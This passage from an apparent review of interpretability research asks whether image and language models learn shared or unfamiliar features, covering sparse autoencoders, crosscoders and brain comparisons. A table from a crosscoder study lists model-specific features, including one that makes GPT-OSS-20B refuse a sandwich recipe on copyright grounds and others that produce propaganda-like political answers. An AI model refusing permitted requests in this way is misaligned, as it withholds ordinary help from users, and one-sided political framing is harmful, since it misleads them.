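For dimension 1 in both models, the score is (12 + 12)² / (25 × 25), or 0.92. Both dimensions seem to be about animals. For dimension 2 in both models, it is 12² / (25 × 25), or 0.23, because they share only the lorry. The method pairs each dimension in one model with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs with the highest total score. Here it pairs dimension 1 with dimension 1 and dimension 2 with dimension 2, because the other pairing scores only 0 and 0.13.

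Lists without negative numbers always agree to some extent, so Mahner and colleagues also correct for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did with captions. If shuffling gave a score of 0.2, that would become the new zero, and the scores of 0.92 and 0.23 would become 0.90 and 0.04. A dimension's final score is its average over the other 161 models, so a dimension that matches almost perfectly in half of the models and not at all in the rest scores about the same as one with a moderate match in all of them.

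The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of about 0.2. Mahner and colleagues call the high-scoring dimensions universal and the low-scoring ones model-specific, but a low score means only that a dimension is unmatched.

### What people could read

To find out what the dimensions were about, Mahner and colleagues sorted similar ones into 1,059 groups and picked one from each group. For each dimension they picked, they showed online participants the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, using at most one per kind of object. The participants chose whether the photographs shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither.

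Participants found nothing in common in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared ones. Among the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent had a common meaning, such as food or animals, with or without a common appearance. The proportion of dimensions with only a common appearance, such as a round shape or a certain texture, was about the same at every level of sharing.

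The pattern also holds without the participants. Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension's loadings from the names of the objects, using language-based measures of how related the names are. The better the names predicted a dimension, the more widely models shared it (correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two measures of relatedness). They also tried simple image statistics such as colour and contrast, but how well these predicted a dimension had zero correlation with how widely models shared it.

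People found the more widely shared dimensions easier to interpret in three earlier layers as well, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.55. These layers are a useful check because the last layer before the output might favour nameable categories, since many of the models have to name objects next. The shared dimensions in early layers were less often about meaning, however.

Most of the widely shared dimensions were legible, and most of the others were not. About a fifth of the least shared dimensions were legible, however, so a model can have a legible feature with no close match in other models. The 4 per cent of widely shared dimensions that participants could not interpret are the study's closest candidates for features that many models use and nobody can describe. They are worth a closer look, although hasty ratings could easily explain a few of them.

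### Importance, accuracy and size

Mahner and colleagues tested how much each dimension matters by removing it and measuring how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely models shared the dimension (a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions). Studying only the shared dimensions would therefore miss much of what makes a model treat two photographs as similar or different.

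The test removes a dimension from a summary of the model's similarities, not from the model itself, so it does not show whether the model's answers depend on that dimension.

Sharing did not increase with accuracy or size, which was the other surprising result. Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions. Among the 101 models with a published accuracy at naming objects, the rank correlation between this average and accuracy was −0.04. Among all 162 models, the correlation between the average and the number of parameters was 0.08.

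Huh and colleagues expect larger and better models to be more alike, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites several earlier findings that they are. Mahner and colleagues' result may differ because of their measure. Their scores rank the models much as CKA does (a correlation of 0.89), and CKA's apparent rise with capability shrank the most when Gröger and colleagues corrected the measures. As models improve, they might still agree more about nearest neighbours without agreeing more on the dimensions that organise the whole collection.

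The first result means that the part people find hard to read is substantial, but the second gives no sign that this part grows as image models improve, at least in the range these models cover. The second result also gives no reason to expect that scale alone will make image models' features more uniform.

Training models further to match human judgements of similarity did increase sharing. Mahner and colleagues tested nine models that other researchers had trained this way. The average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and eight of the nine improved. They found no reliable effect of architecture or of a larger training set, but some of these comparisons involved only nine to twelve models and could have missed a moderate effect.

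### Shared features and brains

Mahner and colleagues also compared the models with recordings from two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted this activity better (a correlation of 0.74). Within each model, the more shared half of the dimensions also predicted it better than the less shared half.

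Human judgements gave a similar result. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at millions of sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. Choices based on the more shared half of a model's dimensions matched people's choices 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the less shared half and 33 per cent for guessing. The more shared half beat guessing by more than twice as much as the less shared half did, but neither did very well.

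The macaque result makes it less likely that models share these features only because people put them into captions and labels. Macaques have no words for food or animals, yet their brains respond in ways that the shared dimensions predict. But labels could still have helped determine which of the many features useful to primates the models learned.

A year earlier, Chen and Bonner (2025) had reached similar conclusions with a different method in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined more than 200,000 *principal components*, which are independent directions in a network's activity, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They tried to predict each component from a weighted combination of each other network's activity, and used the median accuracy across those networks as the component's sharing score. They then tried to predict the same components from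 brain scans of eight people looking at the same pictures.

Most components scored close to zero on both tests, even in 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The components that other networks did share were usually the ones that the brain scans predicted. The two scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 in three sets of networks, one varying only the starting point, one only the architecture and one only the task.

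Chen and Bonner also found that the most shared components were more closely related to meaning than the least shared ones. They studied the last layer before the output in networks trained on different tasks, and compared how its components arranged 73,000 pictures with how similar the pictures' captions were in meaning. The correlation was 0.37 for the 100 most shared components and 0.00 for the 100 least shared.

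According to Mahner and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues likewise found in a 2024 preprint that the structure image models share resembles activity in the human visual cortex more than unshared structure does. Three studies have therefore found that shared structure is closer to biological vision than unshared structure is. The studies are not fully independent, because Bonner is an author of both studies described above.

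Chen and Bonner's results appear to conflict with those of Mahner and colleagues on one point. In Chen and Bonner's networks, the shared components tended to be the ones along which activity varied most, which suggests that the unshared ones are minor. The results probably differ because Chen and Bonner kept every component, including a huge number of very small ones, while Mahner and colleagues kept only the 50 dimensions that best reproduced each model's similarities. Most of a network's smallest features may well be unique to it, but among its main features, importance doesn't reliably predict whether other models share them. Even some of the ten largest components in Chen and Bonner's networks had low sharing scores.

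### The comparison of 630 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 image models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The image models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed captions. More accurate image models resembled the brain more (a correlation of 0.53), and so did language models with better test results (0.89).

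Larger models tend to perform better, and size alone can raise CKA, the measure Shen and colleagues used. In a later presentation of the work, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, they controlled for size, and the correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.54. The 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* also describes the language result more cautiously, as agreement about the meaning of what is in the pictures.

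This study measured how closely each model resembles the brain, not which features the models share. Two models could resemble the brain equally well in different respects. When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by which brain regions their layers resembled, models with similar architectures fell into the same groups, so differences in design persisted.

The results could hold even if sharing were unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy and sharing can each correlate with resemblance to the brain without correlating with each other, just as height and practice can both correlate with skill at basketball even if tall people practise no more than others.

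Shen and colleagues also followed a few models through training. In image models, resemblance to the brain reached about 85 per cent of its maximum in the first fifth of training, while accuracy improved more gradually. In the middle layers of language models, the resemblance rose early and then fell somewhat. This pattern is similar to that of the Stockfish concepts that became easier and then harder to read in AlphaZero, and it is no better evidence of alien thinking.

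### Could the unreadable dimensions be noise?

A dimension that people can't interpret and that doesn't appear in other models might come from the search rather than the model. The search for 50 dimensions starts from random numbers, so its results can vary. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated it five times for each model and scored the results against one another in the same way as before. They treat the median score, 0.84, as a ceiling, because a dimension can hardly recur more reliably in other models than in the same one.

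The best score, 0.54, is about 64 per cent of this ceiling. More importantly, a typical dimension scores 0.84 when the search is repeated on the same model but only about 0.2 in other models, and noise in the search can't explain most of that gap.

Instability might still explain the least shared tenth of the dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the search, a quarter of all dimensions scored below 0.75 for stability, and the lowest scored 0.23. They report these figures only for all the dimensions together, so the least shared tenth could consist largely of unstable ones. Plotting each dimension's stability against its sharing score would settle this. If the unreadable dimensions were as stable as the others, they would be much better candidates for unfamiliar features.

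The ceiling also doesn't account for randomness in training, because every repetition used the same trained model. Mahner and colleagues expect that retraining the models would lower it, and Chen and Bonner's results from 20 networks with different starting points suggest the same. A feature that appears in only one training run is still a real feature of that model, but it is weak evidence of what image models learn in general.

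Even a stable dimension may be unreadable for uninteresting reasons. Nearly all pairs of photographs have some similarity above zero, and dimensions can only add similarity, so one or more dimensions may become a catch-all for similarity the others don't account for. A catch-all could contribute a lot to the total without representing anything in particular. Mahner and colleagues' example of an unreadable dimension might be one of these. All ten participants found nothing in common in its photographs. Three language models also described the photographs. Two of the descriptions mentioned only a mix of unrelated subjects, such as animals, food and people. The third also called the photographs varied, but added that many showed a single colourful subject against an uncluttered background.

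A dimension may also be a mixture of features, because networks can store several in the same neurons. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate them. Two ordinary features, such as shiny surfaces and indoor lighting, could be hard to recognise when combined.

The one-to-one pairing creates a similar problem for the sharing score. Suppose one model has a single dimension for animals, while another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds. If the two groups are equally large and have equal loadings, the squared cosine between the animal dimension and either of the others is only 0.5. The method can pair the animal dimension with just one of them, so it has to pair the other with a dimension that matches less well. All three dimensions are legible and the two models represent much the same information, but the scores would make the models look considerably different.

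### Twenty seconds per dimension

Participants also judged the photographs quickly, completing 18 grids in about six minutes, or 20 seconds per grid. "Neither" therefore means that a few members of the public saw no pattern in 20 seconds, not that people cannot express the concept, which is what would make it alien. Even the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, with much more expertise, needed worked examples before their scores improved.

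The grids may also have obscured some simple features. Each grid showed at most one photograph of each kind of object, so a dimension that responded only to accordions would have appeared as one accordion and 63 other objects. Participants might well have called it meaningless, even though such a narrow feature could be easy to name once somebody knew what to look for.

### Everyday photographs and human tasks

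The photographs come from a collection designed to cover the objects that people have words for. Differences between nameable objects are therefore bound to be prominent in the similarities, and a dimension for something without a name could appear only as an odd assortment of objects. Mahner and colleagues repeated their measurements on a second collection, which also showed everyday objects but in cluttered scenes and from unusual viewpoints, and the models kept roughly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.81).

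Object categories do not fully explain the link between sharing and brain activity. When Mahner and colleagues controlled for how strongly each model's dimensions followed the categories, the correlation between sharing and macaque brain activity was 0.76, slightly higher than before. The correlation between sharing and human judgements fell from 0.76 to 0.58. They also looked for sharing within single categories, where models might agree on subtler distinctions, but 12 photographs per category were too few to detect any.

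The choice of models matters at least as much as the choice of photographs. At least 64 of the 162 models learned to sort pictures into the same 1,000 categories chosen by people. A dimension's score depends on which other models it is compared with, so features that help with this task have an advantage. Among 25 networks with the same design and training pictures but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least widely shared. The noise-removing network might have scored much higher if it had been compared with other networks trained to remove noise.

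Untrained networks can have plenty in common simply because they process the same pictures in similar ways. Mahner and colleagues took 79 architectures with random weights and scored their dimensions against those of the trained models. The average was 0.047, barely above the 0.030 for pure noise. When they scored the untrained networks against one another, the average was 0.223, slightly higher than the average among the trained models. Chen and Bonner found that the most shared components of untrained networks mostly captured broad patterns of light and dark, and had almost nothing to do with the meaning of captions.

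Chen and Bonner make the same point with a thought experiment. Networks trained to count the red pixels in a picture would all share that feature, but it would have little in common with the features of ordinary networks or the brain. A more relevant case might be 162 networks trained to identify which camera took a photograph. They would presumably share features for faint patterns in the camera's sensor, and nobody could identify those features by looking at a grid of 64 photographs.

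The link between how widely models share a feature and how easily people can read it has therefore been measured only in models built for human purposes and tested on familiar objects. It has at least two possible explanations. The visual world may have a structure that any good visual system comes to represent, including those of people and macaques. Or people may have selected tasks, pictures and models that favour their own categories. The macaque recordings somewhat support the first explanation, the differences between tasks support the second, and both may be partly true.

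### Why this does not test superhuman concepts

A superhuman concept has to support better than expert performance, and naming everyday objects offers little scope for this because the right answer is whatever people call the object. A model may be faster than a person or know more breeds of dog, but training does not reward it for finding better categories than the ones in the labels. In chess, the rules determine who wins, so AlphaZero could win more games by using an idea that no human player had thought of.

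The comparisons with brains and human judgements can't fill this gap, because they measure success by resemblance to people or macaques. A feature that improved on human vision would lower a model's score if it led the model to group objects differently. The unreadable dimensions could include such a feature, but they could also include noise, mixtures and accordions, and these studies don't distinguish between them.

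A suitable test would need images whose labels do not come from human judgement, such as medical scans labelled with what later happened to the patient. Researchers could train several models separately, keep those that predicted outcomes better than specialists did, and compare their dimensions in the same way. They would then have to remove each dimension from the models themselves to see which ones the better predictions depended on, and give specialists far longer than 20 seconds to identify those dimensions.

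## Language models: what unmatched features are

Comparisons of language models began with single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studied five models with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through each model and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens.

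For each neuron in the first model, Gurnee and colleagues found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four correlations. With so many candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well by luck, so they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the best mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

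In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) counted as universal, compared with 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Neurons that recurred in one of the other models usually recurred in all four, since a universal neuron's highest and lowest correlations across those models differed by about 0.1 on average.

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron like this. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, or to places in Canada or Japan. Some were easier to understand from their effects, such as one that made an opening bracket less likely to come next.

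The evidence about the other 99 per cent of neurons is less direct. Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as a detector for one thing should be. The activity of the others usually followed roughly a bell curve, as we would expect from a neuron that mixes many features. Two models could have the same features and mix them differently, so an unmatched neuron may well be a mixture of familiar features.

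*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and that over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of four models trained from different random seeds. The maps had the same overall shape, but one part developed differently in two of the models, and the researchers did not know why.

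### Two dictionaries for one model

Since single neurons mix features, most researchers now use sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction of the model's activity.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose tested how much an autoencoder's dictionary of features depends on its random seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model built for research. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same text in the same order, so only their seeds differed. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, as Mahner and colleagues did with image models. They counted a feature as shared if matching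 by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, and if both vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The 30 per cent figure mentioned earlier comes from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. In both cases the two dictionaries describe the same model, so none of the unmatched features can reflect differences between models. Finding 42 per cent agreement between two different models with this method would therefore not be evidence that the models differ.

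Paulo and Belrose then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other eight dictionaries, only about 1 per cent would have no match in any of them. The actual share was about 35 per cent. The dictionaries therefore seem to have a stable core and a large remainder that depends on the seed. Frequently active features tended to be in the core, with many exceptions.

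Some features may go unmatched because there are many reasonable ways to divide up a model's activity. One dictionary might have a single feature for punctuation, while another has separate features for commas and full stops. Paulo and Belrose think of features as useful categories that can be divided further, not as a fixed list to be discovered. In their experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained for longer overlapped more.

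They also tested whether the unmatched features were readable. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features that recurred in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many of those found in only one also scored well. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The closest feature in the second dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

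One possible remedy is to use an older type of autoencoder that penalizes the total activity of its features (an L1 penalty) instead of fixing how many can be active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of this type's features were shared across seeds, though with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that it is more stable. Another remedy, which they attribute to Marks and colleagues, is to train two autoencoders together and force their features to match. Neither has solved the problem, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

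### One dictionary for two models

It is harder to compare features from different models, because their vectors belong to different spaces and may not even have the same length. A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once. It takes the activity of models A and B on the same text x and works out how active each feature is, which gives a single number fⱼ(x) for feature j. It then uses that number to reconstruct both models' activity:

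activity of A ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) aⱼ and activity of B ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

Each feature thus has one activity level but two directions, aⱼ in model A and bⱼ in model B. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, training should shrink bⱼ to nearly nothing. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖aⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖aⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

If the lengths are 2 and 2, Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If they are 2 and 0.1, Δ is 0.975 and the feature counts as exclusive to A. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classes features as shared when Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to one model when it is above 0.9, and exclusive to the other when it is below 0.1.

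Minder and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the chat version was then trained further to answer users. Because the chat version was built from the base version, the comparison provides little evidence about convergence, but it is a good test of the crosscoder. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, and they found that most of these labels were wrong.

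### How a shared feature gets an exclusive label

The standard crosscoder's L1 penalty on each feature is the feature's activity multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues identified two problems with this penalty.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty reduces every strength by 0.2 but never below zero. The crosscoder then gives the concept a strength of 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the feature appears exclusive to the chat model. The base model still represents the concept, but in the part of its activity that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

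In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of activity. Two exclusive features, one with lengths 1 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 1, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activity equally well, so the penalty does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found examples of this in Gemma, where a feature labelled exclusive to the chat model and another labelled exclusive to the base model had identical directions.

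To detect such errors, they developed a check called *latent scaling*. They take a feature's direction in the chat model, find the multiple of it that best accounts for the base model's activity, and divide this by the best multiple for the chat model. If the two multiples are 0.9 and 1, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature is present in both models, whatever its label. A ratio near 0 suggests a real difference. They calculate the ratio separately for the activity that the crosscoder reconstructed and the activity it missed, which shows whether decoupling or shrinkage caused the error.

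They also tried a different crosscoder, BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, up to a fixed total. Splitting a concept in two uses two places in that total instead of one, so training discourages it. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed the check.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features accounted for the difference in behaviour. They added features from the chat model to the base model's activity, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by how exclusive they were to the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens of the answers, and adding the bottom half closed 6 per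 cent. With the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features would close the gap.

BatchTopK reduces false exclusive labels, but it may make the dictionary depend more on chance. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders that limit the number of active features are less stable across seeds than those with an L1 penalty. The fixed total of active features also favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, would be chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1 in one model. A crosscoder can therefore miss real differences as well as produce false ones.

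### What survives in different model families

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) made the first comparison of this kind between models with different architectures. It compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. To counter the preference for shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance into one part for both models and one part for each model alone. A feature in one model's part can't be used to reconstruct the other model's activations.

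They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder did, but generally also produced more false ones. In real models, the researchers choose the number of exclusive features, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are. In the main experiments they set the exclusive parts at 5 per cent, and training would have filled those parts with features even if the models had been identical.

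Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity in another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activity to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered both models, which means adding the direction to a model's activity while it writes, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. A score of 5 meant that the translated feature did something completely different. All the features in this table scored 5:

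| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT |
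| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

The effects were specific to one model. Across 30 prompts, strengthening the Llama feature steadily increased Llama's claims of American superiority, while the translated version had almost no effect on Qwen. The last row is a weaker replication than it seems because that DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3 model, as its name indicates.

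Some features depended on the crosscoder's seed. Three crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen all found the broad feature for alignment with the Communist Party, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism. They also found narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending less reliably.

A feature can also be called "exclusive" to one model even if the other model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party. They claim that Qwen has a separate direction for it, which affects its answers, and that Llama has no corresponding direction. The score that supports this claim is only a proxy, because a linear map that reproduces a model's activity well overall might still translate a rare feature badly, making the feature look more exclusive than it is.

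### Legible models or selective reports?

Anyone can understand the features in the table, and none is a candidate for an alien or even a superhuman concept. This is partly because of how Jiralerspong and Bricken chose them. A language model wrote an explanation of each exclusive feature, and they picked those whose explanations sounded potentially concerning, then tested them by steering. The first step would have excluded any feature that nobody could describe, however much it influenced the model. They also state that most of the exclusive features did not capture any meaningful difference in behaviour, and that some were uninterpretable.

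The researchers had expected to find political features because of earlier work, but not the copyright feature. The method can therefore reveal unexpected differences, though it is much less likely to reveal one that nobody can put into words.

Studies that scored features without selecting them by meaning are more informative. Minder and colleagues scored explanations for all 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had labelled exclusive to the chat model. The features most affected by two errors, shrinkage and decoupling, were clearly the hardest to interpret. The most exclusive features from BatchTopK were about equally interpretable whether or not they came close to failing the check. At least in this case, many of the uninterpretable features were artifacts of the standard crosscoder, and correcting the errors left features that were easier to interpret. These included features for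 false statements by the user, requests for a certain length of answer, and questions about the model's own feelings.

Extending this result to separately trained models would be risky. Developers train chat models to do things that people have asked for, such as refusing harmful requests, so the resulting changes are likely to be easy to describe. Even in the chat model, about 40 per cent of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

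A readability score measures how well an explanation predicts when a feature is active, so it can miss what the feature does. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that barely changed which tokens the model ranked as most likely but lowered its confidence in all of them. They noticed the neuron because of its unusually large weights, not because of the text that activated it. A feature like this might get a low readability score and still have a simple explanation. A good description of the text that activates a feature could also miss the feature's function.

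Features don't capture all of the difference between models. Minder and colleagues tested the part of the chat model's activity that their crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full answers, using the entire dictionary closed 59 per cent of the gap between the base and chat models, and replacing the base model's unexplained part with the chat model's closed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens, the dictionary did much better. The unexplained part could consist of ordinary features for which the dictionary had no room, but a study that reports only features can't show whether it is interpretable.

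A fairer test would start with exclusive features that pass the corrections and recur in several crosscoders trained with different seeds. Researchers would steer the model with a random sample of these features and report how many changed its behaviour but had no description anyone could give. Neither crosscoder study reports this number, so the lack of known alien features in language models is weak evidence that none exist.

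### Agreement on content but not on processing

Models may also use the same information in different ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each in school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense, and recorded each layer's activity at the end of the question. They measured similarity mainly with CKA, which takes the similarities between all pairs of problems in one model and compares them with those in another.

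Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers. The size of the drop is hard to trust because they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and do not explain the discrepancy. The last layers also prepare the next token, and these models divide text into tokens differently, so some of the divergence may be unrelated to reasoning.

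Surprisingly, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. Each group had just over 200 problems, so noise probably inflates both figures, but nearest-neighbour overlap shows the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584). The gap was clear for science and misconceptions but negligible for common sense.

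In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, models should converge most on tasks that can be done in only a few ways, which could include some tasks on which models outperform people. Even then, models may share an algorithm but differ in its details, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

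Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict when one model answers correctly was 66 per cent accurate on other models, only about three points better than always predicting the more common outcome. When they removed the corresponding directions from a model, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of its answers changed, depending on the set of problems. They take this to mean that the shared information has little influence. But the probe may only detect how hard a question is, and removing that information need not change a model's answer.

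Their most useful result may be the baseline from untrained models, which had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher for untrained models. As with untrained image models, this similarity comes from a common design and common inputs, not from learned concepts. Training can therefore make models less alike overall even if some of the features they learn are the same.

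In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two models that write computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, concept by concept. Wilam took the concepts from the grammars of two programming languages, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. One example is the *for* loop, which repeats an instruction for every item in a list.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many different ways and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. A second set of prompts contained the same keyword without the concept. For *for* loops, such a prompt might have the word "for" in a comment. Suppose 200 neurons are active for every *for* loop, and 150 of them are also active for the bare word. The other 50 respond to the concept itself, so the *concept fraction* for *for* loops is 50/200, or 0.25.

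The two models largely agreed on which concepts had high fractions, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in the Qwen model and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in the DeepSeek model. The difference in total depth doesn't explain this gap. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own neurons, while the model determines where and how it processes them.

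With only two models, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from their design, their data or chance. The layers are also less certain than the rankings. Wilam counted a neuron in either model as active if its activity exceeded 0.5, although typical activity may differ between models and layers. For six of the Python concepts, hardly any of DeepSeek's neurons passed this threshold before layers 10 to 12, so the peak at layers 6 to 7 may be based on very few neurons. Wilam tested the effect of switching neurons off only in Qwen and only for Python concepts. Four of the seven concepts passed clearly, two were marginal and one failed.

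Wilam also found a group of nine Rust keywords that shared many neurons in the Qwen model but not in the DeepSeek model. All nine relate to Rust's type system, although they belong to different grammatical categories. Their average overlap was 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. Wilam seems to have chosen the group after seeing how the keywords clustered, so the comparison with random groups exaggerates how surprising the overlap is. Even if the group is real, a Rust programmer would recognise it at once. Every concept in the study came from a grammar book, so the method had little chance of finding one that programmers wouldn't recognise.

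If models process the same concept at different depths, some features may look exclusive because researchers compared the wrong layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on the middle layers of each model, so a feature in the middle of Qwen could have a counterpart much earlier in Llama and still look exclusive. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing neurons across all layers, but their models had the same design. Repeating the comparison of Qwen and Llama with several layers from each model would show how many of the seemingly exclusive features have a counterpart at a different depth.

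## Whether one model's unfamiliar features work in another

In a transfer test, researchers take something that affects one model, but that people cannot see or would not expect, and check whether it also affects a second, separately trained model. This avoids the difficulty of matching one model's features with the other's. Researchers don't need to name the concept beforehand, so in principle the test could detect even an alien one that both models share.

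Suppose a pattern too faint for people to see makes model A mislabel 90 per cent of dog photographs as cats, and model B 40 per cent. If random patterns of equal strength make model B mislabel only 2 per cent, then something specific in the first pattern affects both models.

A successful transfer is better evidence that two models share a behaviour than that they share a feature. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, since the second model may have the feature but need a different input to activate it. For a transfer to count as evidence of convergence, the two models must also be independent, which AlphaZero and its student were not.

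### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Changes designed for one classifier often cause errors in others too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because the changes alter real patterns that help predict what a picture shows.

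A feature here is a function f that gives each picture x a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero after the most damaging small change to each picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. For example, suppose a feature averages +0.2 for cats (y = +1) and −0.2 for dogs (y = −1), and a small change to any picture can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. The average of y · f(x) is 0.2 for ordinary pictures but −0.3 after the worst changes, so the feature is non-robust.

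Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify pictures. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, in another.

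| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
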